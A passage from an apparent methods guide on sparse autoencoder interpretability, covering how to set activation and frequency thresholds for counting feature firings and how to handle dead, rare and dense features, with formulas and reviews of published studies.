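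PatchSAE uses a plain ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Activations can therefore be arbitrarily small, and even a tiny $\tau$ can exclude some of them. In a JumpReLU autoencoder, the same $\tau$ might have no effect. If a feature's learned threshold is 0.5, it has no activations between 0 and 0.5, so counting above 0.1 gives the same result as counting above zero. Another feature in the same dictionary might have a learned threshold of 0.05, and counting above 0.1 would then exclude any of its activations between 0.05 and 0.1.

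For BatchTopK, counts should come from the global threshold used after training, because under the training-time selection, whether a feature fires on a token depends partly on which other tokens are in the batch. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, reports BatchTopK reconstruction errors for two versions of GPT-2 under both batch selection and a fixed threshold. The same version had the lower error under both methods, but these errors are measured over whole dictionaries, so the counts for individual features may still differ between methods.

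### One value for every feature

The simplest counting threshold above zero is a single number $\tau$ for the whole dictionary, but this favors features that fire strongly. As a rough model, if each feature's nonzero activations follow an exponential distribution, with many weak values and a few strong ones, the share above $\tau$ is $e^{-\tau/\mu_i}$, where $\mu_i$ is the feature's activation strength.

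Suppose one feature fires 10,000 times with a mean strength of 0.5, another fires 1,000 times with a mean strength of 5, and both have exponentially distributed strengths. Counting above zero puts the weaker feature ahead by ten to one. With a threshold of 2, its count falls to about 180, while the stronger feature keeps about 670. The order reverses at a threshold of about 1.3.

Applying the same threshold $\tau$ to two features only makes sense if their activations are on the same scale, with each activation multiplied by the length of the feature's decoder vector. A feature's count is then the number of tokens on which it adds a vector of length at least $\tau$ to the reconstruction.

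An absolute threshold does not carry over to other autoencoders. Under the two input scalings described earlier, activation vectors in Gemma-2-2B have an average length of either 48 or about 1, so a threshold of 1 is mild under the first scaling and extremely strict under the second. Setting the threshold as a share of the average length selects the same firings under both. For example, a 5% threshold is 2.4 under the first scaling and about 0.05 under the second.

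Scale can also change within one model as training continues. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, give a formula for the simplest case. If a variable is normally distributed around zero, the chance that it lies more than $\tau$ from zero in either direction is

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{\text{variance}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For a threshold of 2 and a variance of 1, this is 4.6%. If the variance rises to 4, it is 31.7%. The count has grown nearly sevenfold, although nothing has changed except the spread of the values.

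Gupte and colleagues trained two language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, on their own generated text for five rounds. They trained matching controls on real text and applied the original autoencoders to every version. In Pythia, the gap in L0 between the self-trained models and the controls widened over the rounds. In Gemma, the gap was large in a late layer but small in an early one.

They caution that growing variance cannot be the whole explanation. In their simplified model, growing variance does not change the best dictionary, but in the experiments, training the autoencoders further removed most of the L0 gap. Even so, anyone comparing counts before and after fine-tuning should recompute the average vector length and adjust the threshold, because part of the difference may otherwise be just a change of scale.

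Researchers can also set a common threshold from the data, for instance at the median of all positive activations, pooled over every feature in the dictionary. Half of all firings then pass. This threshold adapts to the scale of the autoencoder's activations, but the most frequent features influence it far more than the rest. In a dictionary of 16,384 features with 64 active per token, 40 features (0.2% of the dictionary) that each fire on 80% of tokens would supply half of the pool and largely determine the threshold for all the others. Taking the median of each feature's positive activations, then the median of those medians, gives every feature equal weight.

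### A separate threshold for each feature

Setting the threshold at a fraction of the feature's own maximum avoids the problem of scale, because multiplying all of a feature's activations by ten also multiplies its threshold by ten. Jedryszek and Crook count a feature as firing when its activation reaches 0.6 of its maximum. They had good reason to be strict, because their autoencoder activates 256 of its 2,048 features on every residue. The average feature is therefore above zero on an eighth of all residues, or about 24,500 of the 196,175 in their sample. At 0.6 of the maximum, two of the features they judged interpretable fire on fewer than 20 residues.

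Tjuatja and Neubig (2025), in *BehaviorBox*, chose a much milder rule. They use sparse autoencoder features to find types of text that one language model predicts better than another. For each feature, they take up to 50 words with the highest activations and keep a word if its activation ranks in the top 75% of these words or exceeds 25% of the highest activation. The rule therefore discards at most about a quarter of the words. They call the choice "somewhat arbitrary" but say they needed some cut-off.

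The fraction matters a great deal. For five of Jedryszek and Crook's features, the table shows the share of the feature's preferred amino acid on which it fires.

| Preferred amino acid | At 0.6 of maximum | At 0.3 of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Tryptophan | 98% | 100% |
| Glycine | 9.7% | 52% |
| Cysteine, mainly at zinc-binding sites | 8.1% | 15% |
| Tyrosine | 4.4% | 75% |
| Leucine | 2.7% | 28% |

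At the higher threshold, the cysteine feature covers nearly twice as large a share of its amino acid as the tyrosine feature does. At the lower threshold, the tyrosine feature's share is five times as large. Both rankings are correct, because the tyrosine feature responds moderately to most tyrosines and strongly to a few. Counting at a single threshold can't capture both patterns.

A threshold based on the maximum is also sensitive to outliers, because the maximum comes from a single token. If a feature's activations normally reach 10, the 0.6 rule sets the threshold at 6. One outlier of 30 raises it to 18, and none of the ordinary activations are counted. The start marker has very large activations, so it could easily cause this if the researcher has not excluded it.

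Corpus size has a similar effect, even without freak values. Under the exponential model, the largest of $c$ firings is typically near $\mu \ln c$. The share of firings above a fraction $f$ of that level is $e^{-f \ln c}$, or $c^{-f}$, which leaves a count of

$$c \times c^{-f} = c^{\,1-f}.$$

With $f = 0.6$, a feature that fires 1,000 times has about 16 firings above the threshold. On a corpus a hundred times as large, it fires 100,000 times, with about 100 firings above the threshold. The thresholded count grows only about sixfold, so the measured frequency falls by a factor of about 16. With $f = 0.25$, it falls by a factor of about 3. Thresholded frequencies from corpora of different sizes are therefore not comparable under this rule.

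Setting the threshold as a fixed fraction of, say, the 99th percentile of a feature's activation strengths when it fires, instead of the maximum, largely fixes both problems, because one outlier barely moves a percentile and a percentile does not keep rising as the corpus grows. But if these strengths have a similarly shaped distribution for every feature, the threshold keeps roughly the same share of each feature's firings, and the count reproduces the frequency ranking.

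The choice of maximum also matters. Jedryszek and Crook use the maximum over the whole corpus to decide whether a feature fires. To highlight residues in the examples shown to a language-model judge, they use 0.6 of the peak within each example. A residue in a weak example can therefore be highlighted without counting as a firing.

Quantiles are another way to give each feature its own threshold. In *LLMSymGuard*, Aswal and Hudelot (2025) built a filter that blocks harmful prompts to a small Llama model when certain features activate strongly. They tried three kinds of threshold for each feature: its 90th, 95th or 99th percentile, its mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation, and its maximum. These are sensible choices for a filter, which has to detect whether a prompt activates a feature unusually strongly for that feature, but they work much less well for ranking features by how often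 they exceed their thresholds.

If each feature's threshold is the 99th percentile of its activations over all tokens, every feature that fires on more than 1% of tokens gets the same count, because 1% of tokens are above its threshold. For a feature that fires on less than 1% of tokens, the threshold is zero and the count is its total number of firings. With an average firing frequency of 0.39%, as in the GPT-2 dictionaries described earlier, most features would not be filtered. Computing the percentile over firings only doesn't help either, because keeping the strongest tenth of each feature's firings gives a count of $0.1\,c_i$, which ranks features exactly as their frequencies do.

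The maximum is even less useful as a counting threshold. No activation exceeds the maximum of its own sample, so every feature has a count of zero on the data used to set the threshold. Only activations in new data can exceed it.

Most of Aswal and Hudelot's best results came from the mean plus 2.5 to 3.5 standard deviations. When a researcher computes both over all tokens, this rule treats rare and common features very differently. The mean is $p_i\mu_i$, and the variance, with $s_i$ again the standard deviation across firings, is

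$$p_i\,(s_i^2 + \mu_i^2) - (p_i\mu_i)^2.$$

A rare feature is zero almost everywhere, so both its mean and its standard deviation are small, and nearly all its firings pass. Under the exponential model, where $s_i = \mu_i$, a threshold of the mean plus three standard deviations works out as follows:

| Firing frequency | Threshold, as a multiple of activation strength | Share of firings that pass |
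|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.04 | 96% |
| 1% | 0.43 | 65% |
| 10% | 1.41 | 24% |
| 30% | 2.44 | 9% |

A feature that fires on 30% of tokens is counted on 2.6% of all tokens, only slightly more than the 2.4% for a feature that fires on 10%. In effect, the rule penalizes common features. A researcher who wants such a penalty would do better to set an explicit frequency ceiling.

A single threshold on rescaled activations is usually best for ranking features against one another, because the count then reflects how strongly a feature fires, which its firing frequency does not. Thresholds relative to each feature's own range are better for choosing which examples of a feature to read.

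### How many samples must pass

Many studies add a second threshold, the minimum number or share of samples in which a feature must fire. Jedryszek and Crook require at least 10 proteins, and Tjuatja and Neubig require at least 10 nonzero activations. Counting proteins ensures 10 separate pieces of evidence, whereas 10 activations could all come from one document.

Danilov and colleagues, who studied the assistant character and its personas, give the most explicit reasoning for a minimum share of samples. They wanted features characteristic of a token position, such as the marker that opens the model's turn. Such a feature may not fire in nearly every sample, because an autoencoder often splits one concept among several features that each fire on only part of the samples. Earlier measurements put the average number of parts between about 1.5 and 3. Danilov and colleagues chose 2.5, and if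 the parts divide the samples evenly, each fires on 1/2.5, or 40%, of them. The same calculation would give a minimum of 67% for 1.5 parts and 33% for 3, so 40% is only a rough guide.

The higher floor for "you" and "I" allows for taking the maximum over several occurrences. A sample that contains these words has about two of them on average. If a feature fires on 40% of tokens, independently each time, the chance that it fires on at least one of two is

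$$1 - (1 - 0.4)^2 = 1 - 0.6^2 = 64\%.$$

Danilov and colleagues rounded this down to 60%.

The calculation is useful, but 64% is an upper limit for an average of two occurrences. If a feature always fires on both occurrences or on neither, taking the maximum changes nothing and the share stays at 40%. Variation in the number of occurrences also lowers the share. If half the samples have one occurrence and half have three, the average is still two, but the expected share is 59%. The 60% floor is therefore stricter for features whose firings cluster within samples than Danilov and colleagues intended. It would be safer to measure how the share changes with the number of occurrences, or to use one randomly chosen occurrence from each sample.

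The mix of samples also affects which features a floor removes. The 42,500 samples in this study include 30,000 with roleplay personas, 7,500 with the ordinary assistant and 5,000 with stories. A feature that fired on every story and nowhere else would fire on 12% of all samples, so a 40% floor would remove it unless the floor were applied within each group separately. In a general text corpus, where the average feature might fire on 0.39% of tokens, a floor of 40% of short passages would remove nearly all but the very common features.

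Activation and sample thresholds also interact. The feature in the earlier example fires in 98% of documents of 1,024 tokens. If only one in twenty of its firings passes a stricter activation threshold, its rate per token falls from 0.39% to 0.02%, and its share of documents falls to 18%. It then fails a sample threshold of 40% that it easily passed before, so a study has to report both thresholds.

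Counting a sample when any of its tokens passes the threshold is even looser when any of several features can trigger the count. Aswal and Hudelot tested a rule that blocked a prompt if any of their 134 selected features passed its threshold on any token. Even with thresholds set 3.5 standard deviations above the mean, the rule blocked 91% of harmless prompts. Lowering the thresholds to 2.5 standard deviations but requiring eight features to pass on the same token reduced that to 22%, while still blocking 79% of harmful prompts.

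### Choosing a threshold

With labels, a researcher can try many thresholds and keep the best. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) counts a known feature as recovered if some autoencoder feature matches it closely at any threshold. The match is measured by F1, which combines the share of firings that are correct with the share of true cases found. The best threshold can differ from feature to feature. Without labels, F1 cannot be computed, so the researcher has to choose a threshold on other grounds and then check how much the choice affects the results.

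A histogram of each feature's activations is the best starting point. With 50 bins per feature, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, a dictionary of 16,384 features needs about 820,000 bins, which one pass over the corpus can fill. The histograms then give the number of activations above any bin edge without another run of the model. Without them, setting the threshold at a fraction of each feature's maximum would take two passes, because the maximum is unknown until the first pass ends. A second set of histograms, built from each feature's strongest activation in each document, gives the number of documents above any bin edge.

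Next, the researcher plots activation histograms for a few dozen features, chosen at random across the range of firing frequencies. Some may show a large group of weak activations and a smaller, stronger group, with a dip between them. If the dip is at a similar activation value in many features, it is a natural threshold. Often there is no dip, and the histograms can only narrow the range of candidates. Reading a few examples from just above and just below each candidate helps more. If the examples below a candidate fit the feature's apparent meaning as well as those above it, that threshold is too high.

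The third step is a sweep. Starting from zero and then from the lowest plausible value, the researcher doubles the threshold repeatedly, rebuilds the shortlist each time and records how many of the original features remain. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* uses a suitable measure to compare feature rankings, the Jaccard index:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

The Jaccard index is the number of features on both shortlists divided by the number on at least one. If two shortlists of 100 share 60 features, the index is 60/140, or 0.43. The paper also divides the index by the value expected from random selection. This correction is essential when the shortlist is a large part of the pool, but it can make a shortlist from a large dictionary look more stable than it is. Two random sets of 100 out of 16,384 share an average of 0.6 features, so an overlap of 10 is about 17 times the chance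 level, even though 90 of the 100 features have changed. The number of shared features is easier to interpret and should always accompany the ratio.

Elimadi's study shows that a single cut-off can mislead, although its thresholds apply to circuits rather than activations. A circuit here is a subset of a model's internal connections that reproduces a given share of its behavior on a task. To reproduce 70% of the behavior, the ordinary model needed 512 connections and the model trained to resist attacks needed 1,000. At 95%, the ordinary model needed 16,000 and the model trained to resist attacks needed 2,000. Which model looks simpler therefore depends on the threshold.

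A sweep should also show where the threshold stops being informative. When Jedryszek and Crook varied a cut-off for feature stability, they reported the range over which their conclusion held, the point below which the filter removed almost nothing, and the point above which too few features remained for reliable estimates. Reporting the same three figures for an activation threshold would make it easy to assess. If many features enter or leave the shortlist within the plausible range, the cautious choice is to start with the features that qualify at every threshold in that range, and to list the others with the thresholds at which they qualify.

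## Removing dead and very rare features

At any activation threshold, some features in a dictionary will not fire at all, and many more may fire only a few times. Researchers usually remove these features first, and the best way to choose the cutoff is to look at a histogram of firing frequencies.

The histogram shows the base-10 logarithm of each frequency. On this scale, −2 means 1% of tokens and −4 means one token in 10,000. The average feature in the GPT-2 dictionaries described earlier fires on 0.39% of tokens, which is about −2.4.

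Zero has no logarithm, so plotting code often adds a tiny constant first. This puts all the features that never fired in one spike at the left edge of the plot, at a position that depends only on the constant. Some of these features may be too rare for the sample rather than dead. The rarest features that did fire form isolated bars next to the spike. In a sample of a million tokens, a feature that fires once lands at −6, one that fires twice at −5.7 and one that fires three times at −5.5, with nothing in between.

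Apart from these artefacts, many histograms have two real peaks. The right-hand peak contains features that became useful during training, and the left-hand peak contains features that fire occasionally but seem to do very little. The dip between them is a natural place to set a minimum firing frequency. However, several processes can produce rare or dead features, and some should be fixed by retraining the autoencoder instead of filtering out features.

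### The low-frequency cluster

Anthropic reported the left-hand peak in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), an early study of sparse autoencoders on a one-layer language model, and called it the "ultralow density cluster". In very wide dictionaries, this cluster contained most of the features, which fired very rarely and had no obvious meaning.

Neel Nanda (2023), in *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, found the same thing in a dictionary of 16,384 features trained on a similar model. None of the features was dead, so a filter for dead features would have removed none of them, but about 60% (some 9,800) fired on fewer than one token in 10,000. Nanda could not interpret these rare features, and removing them lowered the share of the model's performance that the reconstruction preserved only from 92% to 91%. Of the first eight features Nanda looked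 at outside this rare group, six seemed interpretable.

The rare features also had nearly identical encoder vectors. For 97.5% of them, the cosine similarity with the group's average was above 0.95. The encoder vector largely determines when a feature fires, and on one input 95% of the group fired together, but their decoder directions had almost nothing in common. A second autoencoder with a different random seed produced a cluster with the same encoder direction. When Nanda trained another autoencoder whose weights had to be orthogonal to that direction, it formed a new cluster around a different direction.

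A single odd input can therefore add a firing to thousands of useless features at once, so requiring at least one or two firings does little to filter out such a cluster. The shared direction also helps identify these features without labels. Features for unrelated rare concepts, such as a chess opening and a tax form, should have encoder vectors that point in different directions. If most of the features in the left-hand peak point the same way, they are probably failed features.

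In February 2024, Anthropic proposed an explanation for the shared direction. Its autoencoders subtract the decoder bias before encoding, so the value that determines whether a feature fires is

$$w^\top(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}.$$

Some of the language model's neurons activate only weakly on any text, so their entries in $x - b_{\text{dec}}$ are nearly constant across tokens. A weight of the opposite sign on such an entry lowers the feature's value by about the same amount on every token, as a lower bias would.

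If a feature has not learned a useful decoder direction, each firing adds to the L1 penalty without reducing the reconstruction error, so training pushes its activation down. Its weights on the informative neurons shrink towards zero, while its weights on the near-constant neurons grow. The near-constant neurons are the same for every failed feature, so these features all end up with the same encoder direction. On this account, the cluster consists of features that the penalty suppressed before they became useful.

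Anthropic reported that experiments on larger models confirmed some implications of this account, but asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results shared at a lab meeting. The evidence on timing is mixed. A commenter on Nanda's post cited Anthropic's 2023 paper as finding that longer training kills more of the rare features. That fits the idea that these features die slowly, because a feature's weights change only when it fires, so the last stage takes very long. But in Nanda's run, the rare features' firing frequency rose after about 1.6 billion of the 2 billion training tokens, from below one in 100,000 to between one in 30,000 and one in 10,000. The position of the left-hand peak thus depends partly on when training stopped, and a frequency floor that separates the two peaks in one dictionary may miss the gap in another.

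### Dead features from activation outliers

The L1 penalty cannot be the only cause of dead features, because TopK autoencoders have no such penalty and can have far more of them. Simon, Adams and Zou (*On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) trained TopK autoencoders with identical settings on many models. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72% were on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within the protein model ESM3, the share ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones.

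They traced the difference to outlier dimensions, entries of the activation vector that are large and nearly constant on every input. Let $\mu$ be the average activation vector. At the start of training all biases are zero, and the value for feature $i$ splits into two parts:

$$w_i^\top x = w_i^\top \mu + w_i^\top (x-\mu).$$

Only the second part varies with the input. When $\mu$ is large, a feature whose encoder vector points away from $\mu$ has a negative value on every input and never fires. A feature whose encoder vector points towards $\mu$ fires on nearly every input and, under TopK, takes a place that another feature could have used.

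Simon and colleagues measure the severity of the outliers as $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each dimension. If the varying part is normally distributed, the expected share of features that are negative on all of $N$ inputs is

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the standard normal distribution function. For 100,000 inputs, $C$ is 4.26. The formula then gives about 0.001% dead features at a $\gamma$ of 1, 20% at 5 and 39% at 15, roughly the value for AlphaFold3. It can never exceed 50%, because about half of all random vectors point towards $\mu$. Competition for the top $k$ places kills many of the rest. With 64 places and 8,192 features, the total share can approach 99.2%.

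Across 454 combinations of models and layers, covering language, vision, protein and genomic models, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of features that were always negative at the start of training, and 0.89 with the share that never made the top $k$.

Removing the outliers provides the best evidence that they cause these deaths. Subtracting $\mu$ from the activations (mean-centering) cut the share of dead features at the start of training from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. Ordinary training can in principle achieve the same result, because the autoencoder's bias gradually approaches $\mu$, but this is slow. On synthetic data with a $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75% to 90% of features were still dead after two million steps.

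In Evo1, a genomic model, 73% of features still started out dead after mean-centering. Only 4 of its 4,096 principal components account for 99% of the variance, so most features never rank in the top $k$. Rescaling the components to equal variance removed these dead features too.

Filtering can remove dead features but cannot recover the concepts they might have represented. On ESM3, a mean-centered dictionary of 2,048 features captured 100 of 187 known biological concepts, while an uncentered one four times as large captured 73. If a large share of a dictionary is dead, retraining it with centered activations is therefore better than filtering it, if retraining is feasible. This is seldom necessary for language models, since Simon and colleagues were able to train autoencoders with no dead features on every language model they tried.

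### Features that fire but do little

An autoencoder can have almost no dead features even when most of its features rarely fire. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK autoencoders with 2,048 features, 256 of them active per token, on a one-layer language model. Over a million tokens, 99.3% of the features fired at least once, so removing dead features would have cut only about 14. If all features fired equally often, each would fire on 12.5% of tokens, but 75.4% fired at less than a tenth of that rate.

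Because the frequencies add up to L0, the remaining quarter of the features must fire often. The 1,544 or so little-used features each fire on less than 1.25% of tokens, so together they account for at most 19 of the 256 firings per token. The other 504 features account for at least 237, so on average each fires on at least 47% of tokens.

A tenth of the uniform rate is useful for diagnosing a dictionary, but it would be too high as a floor for choosing features. A feature at 1.25% fires 12,500 times in a million tokens, which is plenty for studying it and more than three times the average in the GPT-2 dictionaries. Using features equally often is also not a goal in itself. When Baker and Li added a penalty on squared activations, almost no features stayed below a tenth of the uniform rate, but the share of variance the autoencoder explained fell from 90% to 85%.

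An absolute cut-off can have the opposite problem and remove no features beyond the dead ones. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which applies autoencoders to the image encoders DINOv3 and SigLIP 2, defines an "almost dead" feature as one that fires on fewer than one patch in 10 million. For SigLIP 2 on ImageNet, 231 features were dead and 600 were dead or almost dead. On three smaller datasets, the two counts were identical for both encoders. This is probably because those datasets have fewer than 10 million patches, so a feature that fires even once is above the cut-off.

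Even the count of dead features depends on how long the researcher waits for a firing. In *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations*, Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee (2026) trained dictionaries of 10,240 features on a protein language model. In one layer, they counted 51 dead features over a window of 100 training steps but only 9 over 1,000. Baker and Li's training code treats a feature as dead after 1,000 tokens without a firing. That is reasonable for deciding which features to try to revive during training, but a feature that fires on 0.1% of tokens would have a 37% chance of being counted as dead at any given moment.

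### Minimum counts in published work

The table compares published minimum counts, including some mentioned earlier, and converts them to frequencies where possible.

| Work | Minimum | As a frequency | Protects against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tjuatja and Neubig | 10 firings in about 80 million words | 0.0000125% | labels based on a few words |
| Tian and colleagues | 15 examples in 2 million tokens | 0.00075% | too few examples to imitate |
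| Lim and colleagues | 100 firings in 1.31 million tokens | 0.0076% | unreliable averages |
| Chiaburu and colleagues | more than 320 of about 92,700 image regions | 0.35% | too few images to explain and test |
| Jedryszek and Crook | 10 proteins | varies with the number of firings per protein | evidence from a single protein |

The highest of these frequencies is nearly 28,000 times the lowest. The dictionary also affects how strict each one is. Tjuatja and Neubig's dictionary has only 3,000 features, and 50 are active per word, so the average feature fires about 1.3 million times in their corpus. A minimum of 10 firings therefore removes little besides dead features.

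In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used a minimum firing frequency much closer to the average. In their largest dictionaries, which have about a million features, an average feature might fire only 200 times in 2 million tokens. They acknowledge that the minimum excludes rare features that may be important. To test the remaining features, they gave a language model 15 examples on which a feature fires, asked it to write similar texts and measured how often the feature fired on those. Among the 2,061 features that passed their filters in one of these largest dictionaries, frequency had a correlation of −0.06 with the share of new texts on which the feature fired, so the rarer features in this group were no less reliable by this measure.

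Lim and colleagues' second reason for requiring 100 firings was that they were training a classifier to predict which features are stable. Without this minimum, the classifier could have scored well just by recognizing dead features. The share of features that met the minimum was 97.3% with 64 features active per token, 89.4% with 128 and 21.4% with 256. The drop to 21.4% is surprising because quadrupling the number of active features also quadruples the average firing frequency. As in Baker and Li's dictionary, a minority of features must have accounted for nearly all the extra firings.

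Like PatchSAE's patch count, the image floor used by Chiaburu and colleagues favors features that cover large areas. They pool each image's patches into a grid of 16 regions and require a feature to be positive in more than 320 regions, the number in 20 fully covered images. Their sample of bird photographs has 5,794 images of 200 species, or about 29 per species. A feature for the whole body of one species could cover 12 regions in each of its 29 images and pass with 348. A feature for the same bird's beak, covering one region per image, would have 29 and fail. Counting images instead of regions would give both features a count of 29.

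These minimums aren't designed to remove a cluster of failed features, and some would let one through. By the end of training, most of Nanda's rare features fired on between 0.003% and 0.01% of tokens. In 2 million tokens they would fire 63 to 200 times, well above Tian and colleagues' minimum of 15. The 100-firing minimum would remove only part of the cluster. To remove such a cluster, a researcher has to find the dip in their own dictionary's histogram and then check the encoder vectors of the features to the left of the dip.

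### What a floor costs

A feature below a minimum count may still be good, because a low count shows only that the sample has too little evidence about it. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* reports no correlation between a feature's frequency and how well its written explanation predicts its firings. The feature for a raised half of the diaphragm fired on 0.03% of samples and had an F1 score of 0.97 on this measure. In a sample of 100,000, it would have fired only about 32 times, so a minimum count of 100 would have removed it.

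The feature was even that common only because the data were chest X-rays. In a general corpus where one document in 10,000 is a chest X-ray report, a feature that fired in the same share of those reports and nowhere else would fire in about one document in 31 million. Almost any frequency floor would remove it. A floor therefore removes features for whatever is scarce in the corpus, which could be a medical condition, a minority language or a rare kind of harmful request. It is better to keep the excluded features on a separate list, marked as untested, than to discard them.

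The simplest way to get more firings of a rare feature is to use a larger corpus. Collecting 100 firings of a feature that fires once in 10 million tokens would take about a billion tokens. The extra tokens are worthwhile when many features sit just below the floor and their encoder vectors point in different directions. They are wasted when the low-frequency features all share one direction, and they can do harm because a fixed minimum count becomes more lenient as the corpus grows. Ten times as many tokens would lift most of Nanda's cluster over a minimum of 100, so researchers should keep a separate frequency floor at the dip in the histogram.

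A researcher interested in a particular field can use far less text by choosing a targeted corpus. In the hypothetical example above, replacing the general corpus with chest X-ray reports makes the feature 10,000 times as common. Nobody has to label individual reports, although choosing the corpus builds in a judgment about what matters. The new frequencies can show that a feature has enough examples to read, but they are not comparable with those from general text and should not be mixed into a ranking of the whole dictionary. In a survey of everything a model represents, targeted corpora help only with the fields the researcher thinks of.

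Requiring a minimum number of distinct documents, the safeguard against clustered firings described earlier, is nearly always worthwhile because it needs only one more counter per feature. It also guards against odd inputs like those that activated most of the features in Nanda's cluster. Removing near-duplicates before counting keeps a software license copied into 50 files from counting as 50 documents. Setlur and colleagues dealt with the same problem in proteins by grouping similar sequences, with a cut-off of 30% sequence identity, and sampling at most one protein from each group.

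## Handling features that fire on a large share of inputs

Dense features fire on a large share of all tokens. Researchers usually drop features that fire on more than about 10% of tokens, because the examples that activate a dense feature most strongly tend to share no visible pattern. For instance, they might come from a recipe, a court ruling and a table of football scores.

Dense features are few, but they can account for much of a dictionary's activity. When L0 is 64, at most 640 features can fire on more than 10% of tokens, because the frequencies add up to L0. That is 3.9% of a dictionary of 16,384 features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) found that a median of 0.02% to 0.04% of features fire on more than 90% of inputs, or about three to seven features in a dictionary of that size. The highest share was 10.18%, in a JumpReLU autoencoder trained on a Pythia model.

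A frequency ceiling, like a floor, does not carry over between dictionaries. In the GPT-2 dictionaries described earlier, 10% is about 26 times the average frequency, but in Baker and Li's dictionary it is below the average. The ceiling also has to apply to the share of tokens a feature fires on, because a 10% ceiling on the share of long documents would remove many ordinary features.

### How averages hide dense features

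Researchers often judge a dictionary by the average interpretability score of a random sample of its features. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), in research notes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, argued that this average hides uninterpretable dense features. They imagined a dictionary in which a few uninterpretable features together reconstruct the whole activation vector, while a vast number of others each detect one pair of adjacent words. The dictionary would have an excellent average score because nearly all the sampled features would be word-pair detectors.

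Their remedy is to weight each feature's score $s_i$ by its firing frequency $p_i$. The two averages are

$$\bar{s}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{F}\sum_{i=1}^{F} s_i, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{\sum_i p_i s_i}{\sum_i p_i} = \frac{1}{\text{L0}}\sum_{i=1}^{F} p_i s_i .$$

The uniform average is the expected score of a feature picked at random from the dictionary, while the weighted average is the expected score of a firing picked at random from the text. The weighted average is closer to what a researcher sees when looking up the features active on a given sentence.

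Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 features and an L0 of 64. Of these features, 64 are dense, each firing on half of all tokens, and score only 0.1. The other 16,320 score 0.8. The dense features supply 32 of the 64 firings per token, so

$$\bar{s}_{\text{uniform}} = \frac{64 \times 0.1 + 16{,}320 \times 0.8}{16{,}384} \approx 0.797, \qquad \bar{s}_{\text{weighted}} = 0.5 \times 0.1 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.45.$$

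Dropping the 64 dense features would raise the uniform average by 0.003 and the weighted average by 0.35.

A random sample of features works poorly for the weighted average. A sample of 100 from this dictionary would contain no dense feature about two-thirds of the time, and the estimate would then be 0.8 under either formula. A better method is to score every dense feature and a random sample of the rest, then combine the two groups' scores, weighting each group by its share of all firings.

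Weighting also makes the result depend heavily on the scores of dense features, which are hard to measure. In the intruder test, for example, one of the five passages must not activate the feature. If a feature fires independently on 30% of tokens, only about one in 90,000 32-token passages contains no firing. Real firings cluster, so such passages do exist, but they are unusual texts. A dense feature may therefore score low partly because the test was designed for sparse ones.

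### Training dense features away

The usual sparsity penalty does little to prevent dense features. As Smith and colleagues point out, an L0 penalty depends only on the mean firing frequency, so one feature that fires on 50% of tokens costs the same as 500 features that each fire on 0.1%. They added a term for squared frequency. With $p_0$ as the frequency at which this term starts to dominate, the penalty is proportional to

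$$\sum_{i=1}^{F} p_i\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{p_0}\right).$$

If $p_0$ is 10%, the one dense feature now costs 3.0 and the 500 sparse ones together cost about 0.5.

The tests used dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty removed most dense features and left the rest of the frequency histogram nearly unchanged, but reconstruction was slightly worse. Uniform averages of interpretability showed no clear pattern, while weighted averages generally favored the new penalty over the standard one. Within the dictionaries examined, features that fired more often tended to be less interpretable.

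That trend is not universal. *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* found no correlation between the two. Even in the DeepMind dictionaries, some of the frequent features that survived the new penalty were interpretable.

In *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, Smith and colleagues were unsure whether removing dense features was an improvement, because the penalty might only split each unreadable dense feature into several unreadable sparser ones. A reader objected in a comment that dense features might be the axes of a subspace the model uses all the time, in which case splitting them would raise interpretability scores but make the dictionary a worse description of the model.

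### Removing the dense subspace and retraining

In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues tested whether dense features come from the language model or from the training of the autoencoder. They took an autoencoder trained on layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B, and found the subspace spanned by its dense features. They then set the model's activations to zero within that subspace and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. As a control, they did the same with the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense features.

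The new autoencoder learned almost no dense features, whereas the control learned many. This held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. Longer training did not remove dense features either, since their number stayed constant after about the first 100,000 steps.

Dense features did not come back after their subspace was removed, so something in the model's activations must cause them. Nanda's cluster of rare features, by contrast, formed again around a new direction, as one would expect of a training failure.

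The experiment is weaker evidence about individual features. Its control matched the number of features removed but not the variance removed, which was probably larger for the dense features. A subspace that is active on most tokens could also matter to the model's computation even if the autoencoder's features are a poor choice of axes for it.

### Opposite pairs

Most dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues defined an antipodality score. With $w_i$ as the encoder vector of feature $i$ and $d_i$ as its decoder direction, the score is

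$$A_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \big[\cos(w_i, w_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)\big].$$

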